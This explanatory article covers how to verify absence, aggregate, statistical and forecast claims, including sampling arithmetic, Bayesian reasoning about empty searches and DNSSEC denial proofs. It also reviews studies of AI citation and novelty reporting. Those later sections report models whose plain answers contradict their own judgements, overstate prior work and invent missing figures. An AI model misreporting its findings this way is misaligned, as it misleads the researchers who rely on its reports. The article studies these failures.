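# Claims that resist short verification: absences, aggregates, statistics and forecasts

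## What makes a claim hard to verify from a short source?

Verifying a claim means establishing that it is true on evidence other than the word of the person who made it. For many everyday facts, that evidence is short. Someone who doubts that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 can check one sentence in an encyclopedia. Developers of AI question-answering systems have built this kind of check into software. The system attaches a supporting passage to its answer, and the reader compares the two.

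Claims such as "nobody has ever done this", "most studies agree", "one in five" and "it will happen by 2030" are hard to verify from a short source because each covers more ground than a single passage can. Several professions have to deal with such claims anyway. Lawyers certify that a search of company files missed little of importance, auditors vouch for inventories they have only sampled, and forecasters build track records by which others can judge them. Their evidence is weaker than a quotation, but they can often quantify how weak it is.

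### Answers with a quotation attached

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system from the AI company DeepMind. The system sent a question to Google Search, passed the resulting web pages to a language model with 280 billion parameters, and had the model write a short answer followed by a passage from one of the pages. Software restricted the passage to exact text from the page. This prevented invented quotations, but people still had to judge whether the passage supported the answer.

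Paid raters saw a question and two candidate answers, each with its passage. They marked an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply in a conversation, and "supported" if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true" without any further information. They then chose the answer they preferred. The developers trained a second model to predict these judgements and used its scores to pick the best of up to 64 candidates. In some versions, they also used the scores to train the answering model further. The ratings therefore influenced what the system claimed.

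The best versions of the system gave plausible, supported answers to 80% of short factual questions drawn from real search queries, and to 67% of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Human annotators' reference answers, with their own evidence, scored 83.5% on the factual set. When the system declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was lowest, its rates rose to 90% and 80%. The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margin of error is six or seven points either way. The rates also apply only to questions that a passage was likely to settle, because the developers kept only factual questions for which annotators had already found an answer in Wikipedia and forum questions whose top reply contained a link.

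Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters marked 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, against the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect replies, only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. One question asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. The quotation was genuine, but it established only that a source contained certain words. It is good evidence that those words are true only if the source is competent, up to date and meant literally.

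The developers saw a deeper problem in the same example. Red Bull does not make anyone grow wings, but hardly anybody publishes a page saying so. When there is no such page to quote, the format favours a false answer that a page supports.

By 2026 the larger language models could copy text accurately without special software. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of four American clinical guidelines and 222 questions about blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. They asked the models for two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each clinical claim. A program looked for every quotation in the guideline text. A language model was then given the question, the claim and the quotations, and judged whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. Two of the researchers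 labelled 70 cases by hand and agreed with the model's judgements in about nine in ten.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its 658 claims. The quotations fully supported 37.1% of the claims and at least partly supported 97.7%. In one answer, the model recommended 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. Its quotation included the drug, dose and purpose, but not the twelfth week. Sentences with several such details were least likely to be fully supported. Quotations fully supported 28% of claims with 35 words or more, compared with 59% of claims with fewer than 25 words.

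The 37.1% figure varied with the run and the prompt. Two more runs under identical conditions gave about 43% each, for a three-run average of 41.2%, and a prompt that asked for quotations covering every point raised the rate to 54.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reached 78.3% under the original prompt. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same guideline sections for the missing support, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so most of the missing words were in text that Claude Opus 5 had already been given.

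The gap, then, concerns claims that a quotation could support. The researchers generated their questions from the guidelines so that an answer would exist there, and their filter for identifying claims discarded any statement that the guidelines did not cover a subject. Quoting more of the guidelines can close much of a gap like this one, but it would not help with a claim that no sentence in them states. Zhang and colleagues add that a fully supported claim may still be clinically incorrect, because the guideline may be out of date, and that a claim with an incomplete quotation may still be right.

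On the open web, too, a working citation often fails to support the claim beside it, so checking that the source exists isn't enough. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models write cited reports answering 130 research queries. In the frontier models' reports, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. The scoring may explain some of that shortfall, because it counted a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, 37.4% of 4,649 citations to real papers fully supported the claim and another 46.7% supported part of it.

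### Four types of claim

Menick and colleagues also listed claims that no brief quotation could support, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher" and the claim that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". A patient reader could check either claim using public text, but there may be no single sentence that states the answer. Such claims fall into four types.

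An absence claim, which philosophers call a negative existential, is a claim that nothing of a stated kind exists in a stated domain, such as "No pharmacy in this town opens on Sundays." A web page with one pharmacy's opening hours shows whether that pharmacy opens on Sundays, but to verify the claim, the reader needs the hours of every pharmacy in town and some reason to believe that the list of pharmacies is complete.

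An aggregate claim, such as "guests mostly liked this hotel", is about what many sources say or show when taken together. Two people can accurately quote guests with opposite opinions of the same hotel. Menick and colleagues worried about a similar problem in scholarship, where a citation to one study may look convincing to a reader who does not know that several other teams failed to replicate it. Verifying an aggregate claim requires the whole collection and an account of how somebody gathered and counted the items. Even then, the answer may not be yes or no. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses three verdicts, on the ground that a forced choice between "support" and "refute" misclassifies claims whenever the evidence is inconclusive, conflicting or incomplete.

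A statistical claim gives a rate, an average or an association in a population. For example, "one train in five on this line runs late" describes the trains as a group, so a record of one train can't verify it. The evidence is the number of late trains divided by the total number of trains, and the result depends on how many minutes make a train late and which months are included.

A forecast, such as "the bridge will reopen before Christmas", has no direct source when somebody makes it. A line from the contractor's schedule supports a different claim, that the contractor plans to reopen the bridge by then.

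A quotation can report any type of claim. If the railway publishes the sentence "one train in five runs late", a reader can confirm in seconds that it did, but that checks none of the counting behind the figure. The gap between finding a claim in a source and knowing it is true is smaller for the opening of the Eiffel Tower, because the encyclopedia's writers needed only a record of one event.

A claim can also combine these types. "No study has found a link" is an absence claim about a body of research, and "most economists expect a recession" is an aggregate claim about forecasts. Sorting statements by type before checking them is an established practice among fact-checkers. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018) describes a scheme, developed with the British organisation Full Fact, that sorts each sentence from political television into one of seven categories, including quantities, predictions,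 and claims of correlation or causation.

### What a single case can settle

One example is enough to prove "there is an X", but no single example can prove "there is no X", because that claim covers every item in the domain. One example can, however, refute it. The same is true of "all X are Y", which means "there is no X that is not Y". Even a thousand black ravens would not prove that all ravens are black, since a single white raven would refute the claim.

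One counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim or an absence claim, and it can be as short as a quotation. For example, the opening hours of one pharmacy that opens on Sundays disprove the claim that no pharmacy in the town does. A single short source can therefore easily refute an absence claim, but it is very weak evidence for one.

A checker can prove an absence in a small domain by going through every member. Forty-five people have been president of the United States, so forty-five look-ups would settle whether any of them was an AI researcher, once the checker had decided what counts as one. This works because nobody doubts the list of presidents. In a town without a register of pharmacies, the checker would also have to show that no pharmacy is missing from the list, which is itself an absence claim.

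Partial coverage of a domain gives only partial evidence that something is absent from it. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city in which people report whether they have suffered a burglary. If 99% of the population report that they have not, burglary there is at least rare, assuming the reports are truthful. If only 10% have answered, and all of them report no burglary, that is much weaker evidence. Neither result proves that no burglary took place.

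Menick and colleagues proposed using the asymmetry in debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. An absence claim would stand if the opponent, who needs only one counterexample, failed to produce one. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the opponent searched.

They thought that statistical claims would need stronger protocols. A single article about a plant can't settle the claim that fewer than 30% of such articles contain the word "foam", whether or not that article contains it. Single cases also can't settle aggregate claims that use a word like "most". If a forecast says a closed bridge will reopen by Christmas, it is wrong if the bridge is still closed then, but neither outcome refutes a forecast that gives the reopening a 70% chance.

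### What a random sample can establish

Often a single case can't settle a claim and checking every case is impractical, so people usually check a sample. The population is the whole set that a claim is about, such as last year's trains or the citations in a report. A simple random sample is drawn from the population purely by chance, with every item equally likely to be included. If the report's author picks a hundred citations for inspection, they are not a random sample, and the arithmetic below does not apply to them.

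Suppose that a fraction p of the items in a large population is faulty, and that someone checks n of them at random. Each check comes up clean with probability 1 − p, and all n come up clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The detection probability, which is the probability that the sample contains at least one faulty item, is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Food inspectors use this formula to plan their sampling. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), a planning table from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, lists 29 samples for a 95% probability of catching at least one violation when violations affect 10% of the population. The number rises to 59 at a violation rate of 5%, about 300 at 1%, and 2,995 at 0.1%. A fault that is ten times rarer takes roughly ten times as many checks. The formula does not include population size, so 300 checks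 do as much for ten million items as for a hundred thousand.

The same formula can run backwards, from a clean sample to a limit on the fault rate. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm in question. They look for the rate at which a clean sample would have had a probability of only 5%, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The solution is

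p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A clean sample would be even less likely at any higher fault rate, so the checker can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below this value. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the solution is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n random checks find no fault, the fault rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of an operation with a complication rate of zero, and gave it for samples larger than 30. For ten clean checks, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 25.9%.

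If 100 random checks find no faults, the exact 95% upper limit on the fault rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%, and the rule of three gives 3%. If 3% of the items were faulty, 100 checks would catch at least one faulty item 95% of the time. That chance falls to 63% if 1% were faulty, and to less than 10% if 0.1% were. The clean sample is therefore good evidence against a fault rate above 3% but poor evidence against a rate of 1%. In a set of 10,000 items, a rate just under the limit still means nearly 300 faults. Aronson's *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* applies the rule to a larger sample, where an event that does not occur among 1,000 people may still occur in up to 0.3% of later cases. Lawyers apply the same reasoning to the documents that a search left out, in order to limit elusion, the share of those documents that are relevant, and to estimate recall, the share of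 all relevant documents that the search found.

The choice of 95% confidence is a convention, and it matters most when the sample is small. Carter and Woolson use the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, the rate with the treatment is below 31% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence the upper limit is 35%, so the same result no longer rules out a rate of 31%.

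These formulas assume that a check never misses a fault. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. The correction is simple if we know what share of faults the checker catches. Someone who catches only half of them and reports 100 clean checks can put an upper limit of about 6% on the fault rate.

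They also assume that the sample is a small part of the population. For a limited set of items, *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, guidance from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, uses the hypergeometric model, which accounts for an inspector not checking the same item twice. This model gives a higher chance of catching a faulty item. If 6 of 200 items are faulty, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one of them is 98.6%, compared with 95.2% under the simpler formula.

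A figure such as "95%" can also refer to two different probabilities. *Confidence Probability versus Detection Probability*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, distinguishes what an auditor can say before sampling ("we will detect more than five defectives with 95% probability") from what the auditor can say after a clean sample ("we believe with 95% confidence that there are no more than five"). The two probabilities can differ considerably, because the second also depends on what the auditor had reason to expect before sampling. For example, a supplier's batches might each be either perfect or faulty, with 3% of the items in a faulty batch defective. If half of the batches are faulty, a batch that passes 100 random checks has a less than 5% chance of being faulty. If 95% of the batches are faulty, that chance is 47%.

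## Why can no quotation show that something does not exist?

"No X exists in D" is a claim about every member of D, so a passage about some of them leaves open whether X exists among the rest. A random sample that contains no X can show that X is rare in D, but it can't show that X is absent.

Quoting more passages helps to show an absence only if the reader knows that none were left out. Suppose a biographer claims that a poet never mentioned the war in letters to her brother. The biographer could print all forty surviving letters in full, and readers would still have to trust that there was no forty-first. Every proof of absence needs a similar assurance that the evidence is complete, and that assurance is only as reliable as its author's knowledge of the whole domain.

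### Quoting an expert

A reader can often find an expert who has said "there are no such studies", but the quotation proves only that the expert said so. How well it supports the claim depends on how the expert came to believe it. One expert may have spent a year searching the literature, while another may mean that no such study comes to mind, and the quotation reads the same in both cases. Ten articles that quote the same expert still rest on whatever search that expert did, and none of them will change if somebody publishes such a study the following month.

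In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995) advise anyone who hears that "there is no evidence that A causes B" to ask first whether there is any information at all. If nobody has looked, the statement is true whether or not A causes B. Two of their examples were worries in Britain at the time: that antimony in cot mattresses caused some sudden infant deaths, and that people could catch the cattle disease BSE. A government-appointed expert group later found nothing to support the mattress theory. In March 1996, the government announced that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation for a new and fatal human brain disease.

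### When silence counts as evidence

In *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), the philosopher Steven Hales argues that negative claims can be proved. He calls the opposite view folk logic and claims that no professional logician believes it. The law of non-contradiction, that nothing is both true and false, is a negative claim that logicians can derive. For things in the world, he offers the argument that if unicorns had existed, they would have left traces in the fossil record, and since there are no such traces, unicorns never existed.

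The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Hales admits he has not proved the premises, and replies that a demand to prove every premise would never end. He also considers Bigfoot, whose defenders can always say the creature is hiding in the next stand of trees. He says no search will make it certain that Bigfoot doesn't exist, but reasoning from experience doesn't give certainty about positive claims either. "All swans are white" looked well supported until people found black swans in Australia.

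This is right about certainty, but most of what needs proving is in the premises. The second premise is another absence claim, now about fossils, and it depends on someone having looked for them. The first is a claim about search sensitivity, the probability that a search would have found the thing if it were there. Hales treats that probability as 100%, but Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can also be used when the search might have failed.

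Let p be the probability, before the search, that X exists, and let s be the search sensitivity. There are two ways to come back with nothing. Either X exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − s), or X does not exist, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that X exists after an empty search is the first of these divided by their sum:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

If the prior probability that something exists is 50%, an empty search with 80% sensitivity lowers it to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%. An empty search with 20% sensitivity lowers it only to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The table also covers two other prior probabilities and a very thorough search.

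| Probability before the search | After an empty search, 20% sensitivity | 80% sensitivity | 99% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% | 1% |
| 90% | 88% | 64% | 8% |

The formula assumes that the searcher checks every apparent find and discards the false ones. A second search with 80% sensitivity lowers the 17% to about 4% if its reasons for missing things are unrelated to those of the first, but typing the same words into the same database again leaves it at 17%.

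Altman and Bland mainly objected to how doctors regularly misread clinical trials that find no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Such trials are often called "negative", as if they had shown that no difference exists. One of them compared a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. If the difference they considered worth finding had been real, the trial had only a 5% chance of detecting it. A test at the usual threshold also gives a significant result about 5% of the time when there is no difference. A nonsignificant result was therefore about equally likely whether or not the difference was real, so by Bayes' rule it should not, on its own, change a reader's opinion. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95%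 confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, included gaps in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

The mistake can do harm. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had found a significant effect, yet the trials taken together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the individual results for a long delay before doctors recognised the treatment's value. Nine years later, in the letter *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (2004), they found the same error in a trial's conclusion that removing the adenoids was ineffective against further ear infections, when the data were compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk.

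### Where the authors disagree

Altman and Bland write that "we can never prove the absence of a relation", which is close to the saying that Hales attacks. The disagreement is partly about the word "prove", since Hales accepts a probable conclusion. Their subjects also differ. A unicorn either existed or did not, whereas the effect of a treatment can be arbitrarily small. A large trial can rule out a big effect and still be unable to rule out a tiny one, so no trial, however large, can show that a treatment has no effect at all. It can, however, support the claim that any effect is no larger than two percentage points.

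Philosophers also dispute whether "nobody has found one, so there are none" is a legitimate argument. It has traditionally counted as a fallacy, called the argument from ignorance. Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, contends that it is a common and legitimate type of argument with its own structure. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, also sets out a scheme for it, whose conclusion is a presumption, but finds Walton's additions unnecessary and unhelpful. The table above suggests that a general verdict is hard to give because the same sentence can be nearly worthless or nearly conclusive, depending on the search behind it.

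Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the probabilistic account itself. In the version he criticises, absence of evidence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. Scientists who study the distant past seldom have such a high expectation, because so little survives, yet they routinely argue from missing evidence. Brewer thinks they are justified because the argument gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. Bayes' rule does not require a high expectation, since any failed search that had some chance of success lowers the probability a little. But few people would drop a hypothesis because its probability fell from 50% to 44%, and Brewer's account explains why they might still find it worthwhile to ask what happened to the evidence.

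### Absences with a short proof

In a few settings, a short passage really can establish an absence, because something guarantees that the domain is complete.

An official register can show that something does not exist if being registered is what creates it. A limited company comes into being when the registrar enters it, so if a country's register does not list a company, no such company exists there. The searcher still has to use the right spelling and the right country, and to know whether the register includes dissolved companies. A register of births cannot show this in the same way, because children are born whether or not anybody records them. Finding no entry there is like any other empty search, and the search's sensitivity is the share of births that are registered.

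Another is a sorted list. If two headwords are next to each other in a printed dictionary, no word that falls between them in the alphabet has an entry, and a photograph of the two lines proves it. The internet relies on the same idea. Programs look up names such as example.org in a directory called the Domain Name System (DNS). Its security extension, DNSSEC, adds cryptographic signatures so that programs can detect forged answers. Gieben and Mekking (2014), in *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS*, explain why missing names were a problem for DNSSEC's designers. A missing name has no entry for the operator to sign. If the operator signed a general "no such name" message instead, an attacker could copy it and send it in reply to a query for a name that does exist. Nor could the operator sign a separate denial for each missing name in advance, because there are too many possible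 names.

The designers chose to sign the gaps. Gieben and Mekking's example is a small zone, the part of the directory that one operator controls, containing the names example.org, a.example.org and d.example.org. The proof that there is no b.example.org goes like this:

1. The operator sorts the names and writes a record for each one that gives the next name. The records run from example.org to "a", from "a" to "d", and from "d" back to example.org.
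2. The operator signs the three records and loads them onto a server.
3. When a program looks up "b", the server returns the record that runs from "a" to "d", with its signature.
4. The program checks the signature and compares the names. "b" sorts after "a", but the next name after "a" is "d", so there is no "b".
5. The program also has to rule out a wildcard, an entry that supplies an answer for names not on the list. The wildcard's asterisk would sort between example.org and "a", and the record for that gap shows that nothing is there.

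An attacker gains nothing by copying the record covering the gap between "a" and "d", since it rules out only names that really are missing. The proof assumes that the operator has listed every name, which is safe because the operator decides which names exist. The proof covers only this zone at the time of signing, so it can't show that an organisation has no website under some other name.

A later version of the scheme lets operators give up part of this guarantee to keep large zones manageable. Its Opt-Out option allows them to leave out subdomains that do not use DNSSEC. Gieben and Mekking point out that the signed gaps then cannot show whether such a subdomain exists.

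A signed record that no name exists between two others also reveals those two names, and an outsider who follows the records from one name to the next can reconstruct the whole list. *Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson, 2025) sets out a standard that avoids this. The server makes a fresh record for the name in the query, marks that name as nonexistent, and gives a "next name" so close behind it that no real neighbour appears. The reply is shorter and discloses nothing else. However, the operator now vouches for the absence of only one name, where the older record covered a whole gap, and the server must hold the signing key, which makes the key easier to attack. The evidence is now much like an expert's statement that "there are no such studies", except that the operator also controls the list.

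Mathematics has short proofs of absence that need no list. For example, no square number ends in 7. There are infinitely many squares, but the last digit of a square depends only on the last digit of the number being squared. The squares of the digits 0 to 9 end in 0, 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4 and 1. Every whole number ends in one of those ten digits, so the argument is certain to cover every square.

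A proof of impossibility depends on its reasoning having no gap and on its addressing the right statement. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe a theorem in quantum information theory that was widely used for thirteen years before anyone noticed a gap in its proof. Software can now check such proofs step by step, but as they point out, it cannot determine whether the formal statement and its definitions match what a paper claims.

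### What a checkable absence claim contains

Most absence claims rest on a search rather than on a register, signed list or theorem. Gusev and Bernal Neira faced this problem when they had groups of AI agents work on research problems and needed to decide which results were new. They conclude that "new" can only mean "not found in what could be reached at the time". They propose including a record of the search for earlier work with each result, and they count a source as searched only if a person or program retrieved and read it.

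A reader can do very little to check the claim "nobody has tested this drug in infants". A checkable version might read: "On 1 September 2026 we searched two trial registers and one database of medical papers for the drug's three names, each combined with 'infant' or 'newborn'. We counted any trial that gave the drug to a child under one year old. None of the 212 records qualified, but we could not open nine of the papers."

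The longer version states the domain, so a reader who knows of a third register can search it. It also gives the date of the search, which would have to be repeated to cover anything later. It lists the search terms, so a specialist may notice that older papers used a fourth name for the drug. The inclusion rule settles in advance whether a trial in children aged six months to three years would be a counterexample. None of these details measures how likely the search was to find a trial, but checking a sample of the records it left out can help to estimate that. The claim is most open to challenge where access was limited, so a doubter should start with the nine papers that nobody opened.

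## How well do AI systems report what is missing or has never been done?

When reporting on absences, an AI system may overlook a gap in the text it was given, search too little, or reach the right judgement but describe it misleadingly. Researchers have tested for each of these failures, although some tests combine them.

### Gaps in a visible text

The simplest test requires no searching. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave fourteen language models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two texts. Checking a clinical note for omissions is harder because the note rewords its source.

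The researchers scored the answers with F1, a measure that combines the share of the missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. If ten lines are missing and a model lists ten, seven of them correct, it scores 70%. A model that copied out the whole poem would list every missing line but score only about 18%.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 71.2%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6%. Both scored above 95% on the number sequences but only 31% and 40%, respectively, on the code. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 42.0%. On the poems, the smaller model Mixtral 8x7B scored 4.9%, less than it would have scored by copying.

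Three of the models did much better when Fu and colleagues inserted lines from the Harry Potter books instead of removing lines. They found nearly all the insertions in the poems and scored at least 86.2% on the code. The researchers attribute the difference to attention, the mechanism by which these models give weight to particular positions in a text, because a removed line leaves no position to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

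These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. Markers also spare the model from working out where the gaps are, which would help any system that found this hard. GPT-4.1 mini still scored only 52% with every gap marked, so finding the gaps was not its only difficulty. A line of Harry Potter in an old poem may also stand out by its style. All the models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well later models do. The markers suggest a precaution that works with any model, which is to give it a form with a labelled space for each expected item, so that a missing item leaves a visible blank.

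### Documents and figures that do not exist

A research agent, an AI system that searches the web and writes up what it finds, has to notice gaps in material it collects for itself. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Evidence*, tested sixteen systems, including six such agents, on questions with a false assumption built in. GPT-5 marked each answer as a pass or a fail, and human experts reviewed the marks. There were three kinds of question:

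- One asked for the main arguments of an invented report, such as a Goldman Sachs paper on quantum encryption in agricultural irrigation.
- Another asked for a comparison of how two companies' annual reports discussed a subject that at most one of them mentioned.
- The last asked for the same figure from several real reports, for example those of five fund companies, when some of the reports did not contain it.

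Grok Deep Research and Qwen3 in its reasoning mode tied for the best average across the three, at 46.9%, although the researchers grouped the latter separately from the systems that search. Qwen3 with search scored 26.5%, and Qwen's research agent scored 4.1%. A model can't establish that a report doesn't exist without searching, so Qwen3 in its reasoning mode presumably rejected some requests because they sounded implausible. That habit is useful, but a system that denied the existence of every report would also pass the questions about invented reports. A fairer test would include some obscure but real reports.

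All sixteen systems scored 0% on the missing figures. Liu, Tan and colleagues suspect that a table with most of its cells filled leads a system to invent the rest. The zero is hard to interpret, though, because a system also had to find all the reports and read the available figures correctly, and some may have failed at those steps.

### Questions that nobody has studied

When an agent reports a missing figure, it makes a claim about one document, but telling a researcher whether anyone has studied a question requires a claim about a whole literature. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, tested six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic on this second kind of claim and distinguished what the systems judged from what they told the user.

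He took 40 research questions from highly rated papers accepted at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. The papers had appeared after the models were trained. He limited the models' searches to work available before the submission deadline and excluded the paper that answered each question. Given the evidence the models could find, the right answer was always that nobody had studied the question.

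Each model received two requests in separate sessions. The first was the kind a researcher might write, explaining that a project was about to start and asking whether anyone had already studied the question. The second required a YES or NO with a probability, and included the papers the model had retrieved when answering the first. Two other AI models classified each answer to the first request as "studied", "open" or "hedged". An answer counted as open only if it plainly called the question open and its description of earlier work was consistent with that. An answer that called the question open but described related work as having done most of it counted as hedged.

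| System | Judged the question unstudied | Said so plainly in the ordinary answer | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

GPT-6 Sol was asked whether any earlier study had tested if a model could use a few of a person's past decisions to predict what private information they would share in a conversation. Its ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." It cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings and used far more history about each person. When asked for a verdict on the same evidence, the model answered NO and put the probability of an earlier study at 30%.

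Every question in this set was open, so a model that always answered NO would have scored 100%. Zyskind therefore ran a second test that included questions a known paper had answered. With studied and open questions weighted equally, the six systems' judgements were right 89% to 99% of the time. When he supplied the answering paper, 88% to 100% of the ordinary answers also stated clearly that the question had been studied. The ordinary answers were unclear mainly when the question had not been studied.

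Closely related papers account for much of the hedging. In one experiment, Zyskind gave the models four papers on an open question, then replaced only the closest with one that merely shared the topic. Hedged answers fell from 61% to 33% across the six systems, and from 70% to 18% for GPT-6 Astra. The answers also often overstated how close a cited paper came to answering the question, which weakens the case for hedging. On the 40 questions, they claimed 43 times that a paper either answered the question or differed from it in only one core part, such as the method or the outcome. A separate check found 34 of those claims wrong, and the models rejected 31 of the 34 when he asked them to compare the paper with the question. Astra did the separate checking and was also one of the systems under test. When he left out Astra's own answers, the other systems still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims.

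In a comparison of 22 models that all read the same papers, the more capable models judged more accurately and had larger gaps between the two rates. Better judgement alone would widen the gap, but the more capable models also tended to give plain answers to fewer of the 40 questions. The correlation between capability and the share of plain answers was −0.75, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

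This error makes a project seem less novel than it is, so a researcher may drop work that nobody has done. Missing an existing paper would instead lead to duplicated work. To gauge the effect, Zyskind had other AI models read the answers as a researcher might. After 84% of the unclear answers and 23% of the plain ones, the models advised explaining how the project differed from earlier work. They recommended dropping the project after only one of 240 answers. If human researchers react the same way, the error is more likely to make them justify a project unnecessarily than abandon it.

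The "open" labels may be wrong, because peer reviewers accept a paper as new when they know of no earlier one. Each label is therefore an absence claim that depends on somebody's search. If an earlier study existed for some of the 40 questions, the judgement was wrong on those questions and the hedge was partly right. The AI models that classified the answers agreed with each other 87% of the time overall, but no human readers checked their classifications.

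### Putting the judgement into the answer

Zyskind also tried a correction using a fixed template, which gives the model's separate judgement first, then what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's own check of that paper. With the template, Astra's rate of plain reporting rose from 8% to 95%. When all six systems worked from the same papers, their combined rate rose from 52% to 92%.

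Most of this improvement is automatic, since the template copies the judgement into the answer, including any mistakes. With the shared papers, Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly judged that 18% of the open questions had been studied, and its rebuilt answers were plain only for the other 82%. Still, the result shows that the fault lies in how the models write up their findings. Asking them to begin with their judgement helped much less, raising the combined rate from 52% to 63%, because later paragraphs still made the question sound partly answered.

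The template can't help when the search has missed the paper that answers the question. Zyskind tested this with 40 studied questions, leaving the answering paper out of the supplied list each time. Astra still recognised the question as studied in 92% of cases where it could recall the paper from training, but in only 3 of the 14 where it could not. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 3 of 12. The samples are small, but they show how much the earlier judgements depended on what the models had read. If the search missed an obscure paper, a rebuilt answer would be a plain but false statement that nobody has studied the question.

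### Novelty checks in automated research

Some AI systems now generate research ideas and test them with little human help. Most include a novelty check, which throws out already published ideas. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing checks with its own, ClaimNov.

A language model rewrote each of 95 recent machine-learning papers as four proposals that looked new. The lightest rewrite changed only the voice, while the heaviest began from a different theoretical starting point. Each novelty check received a proposal and a list of up to 20 earlier papers, and should have rejected the proposal only when the original paper was on the list. Another 400 ideas came from a model that had read abstracts from a 2025 conference. Every check should have passed these ideas, because no paper on the list had achieved any of their proposed contributions,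 although papers published later had achieved at least one contribution from each idea.

| Novelty check | Disguised copies rejected, of 380 | Same proposals rejected with the original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si et al.'s retrieval filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
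| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter in the top row caught every copy because it rejected almost everything. AutoResearchClaw, which compares wording, rejected no new ideas but missed most of the copies. A developer who measured only one kind of error could have mistaken either filter for an excellent check.

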